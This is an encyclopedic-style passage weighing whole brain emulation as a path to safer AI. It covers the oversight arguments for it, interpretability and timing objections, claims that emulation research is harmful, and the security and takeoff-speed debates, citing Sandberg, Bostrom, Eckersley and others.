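Some supporters of emulation hope it would produce safer machines than other routes to advanced AI. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists one of the field's motives as the hope that AI built like a human brain would be easier to align with human values. Some people concerned with AI safety suggest copying people whose judgment others already trust and running many copies, so that human oversight can keep up with fast machines.

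The argument has some force, because a good copy of a decent person would start with values that nobody had to write down or train into it. But people trust a colleague because of how she has behaved in ordinary life, and a copy would live as software, perhaps alongside a thousand versions of itself. An error in how its synapses change could slowly alter its character after it had passed every test. The copies' opinions would not be independent either, because copies with the same state, seed and input would all make the same mistake, and using different seeds would remove only the mistakes that come from chance.

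The case is weaker still because an emulation would be hard to understand, even if operators could read every voltage in it. Jonas and Kording had that kind of access to a microprocessor, a far simpler machine, and learned little about how it worked. People have long experience of predicting other people from their behavior, which would help with an emulation only as long as the copy remained psychologically normal.

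Emulations may also come too late to help make advanced AI safe. Saad (2025), in *Analytic Philosophy*, contrasts AI companies' impressive progress with the modest progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain, which may not be feasible for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience and so help develop emulation. Emulations might then follow advanced AI fairly quickly, but people would already have had to make that AI safe without them.

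A more serious objection is that the research itself is dangerous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that partial brain emulations could give AI developers what they need to build dangerous brain-like systems long before anyone copies a whole person. The essay concedes that partial emulations might be harder to exploit than it assumes. It also concedes that if another group had already worked out the brain's crucial algorithms, an emulation project would add little danger and might be worth racing to finish.

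Koene and Sandberg concluded instead that emulation research may not help AI research very much, according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*. One reason to agree is that an emulation team can copy a brain's parts without learning how they produce intelligence. This only partly answers the worry, because AI developers might not need to understand the parts either. Sandberg and Bostrom had written in 2008 that emulation research could help AI if somebody could simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a piece of brain is useful on its own. The evidence so far favours Koene and Sandberg, since the detailed models of rat cortex perform no tasks, but those models also lack the learning rules that the critics fear most.

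Copying and speed create other dangers. Someone who stole an emulation could control it in every way its operators could, including by editing the person and trying again. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the case for open research depends on computer security. If the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the technology seems to make it safer, but if insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing may make it more dangerous. They tentatively favour openness.

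How fast emulations could spread depends on which part of the technology matures last. If it is computing power, Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slower than a brain and increasingly complex animals to be emulated before people, which would give society time to prepare. If it is scanning or modelling, computers will already be fast enough by then, and a fairly small project could go from emulating simple animals to emulating people with little warning.
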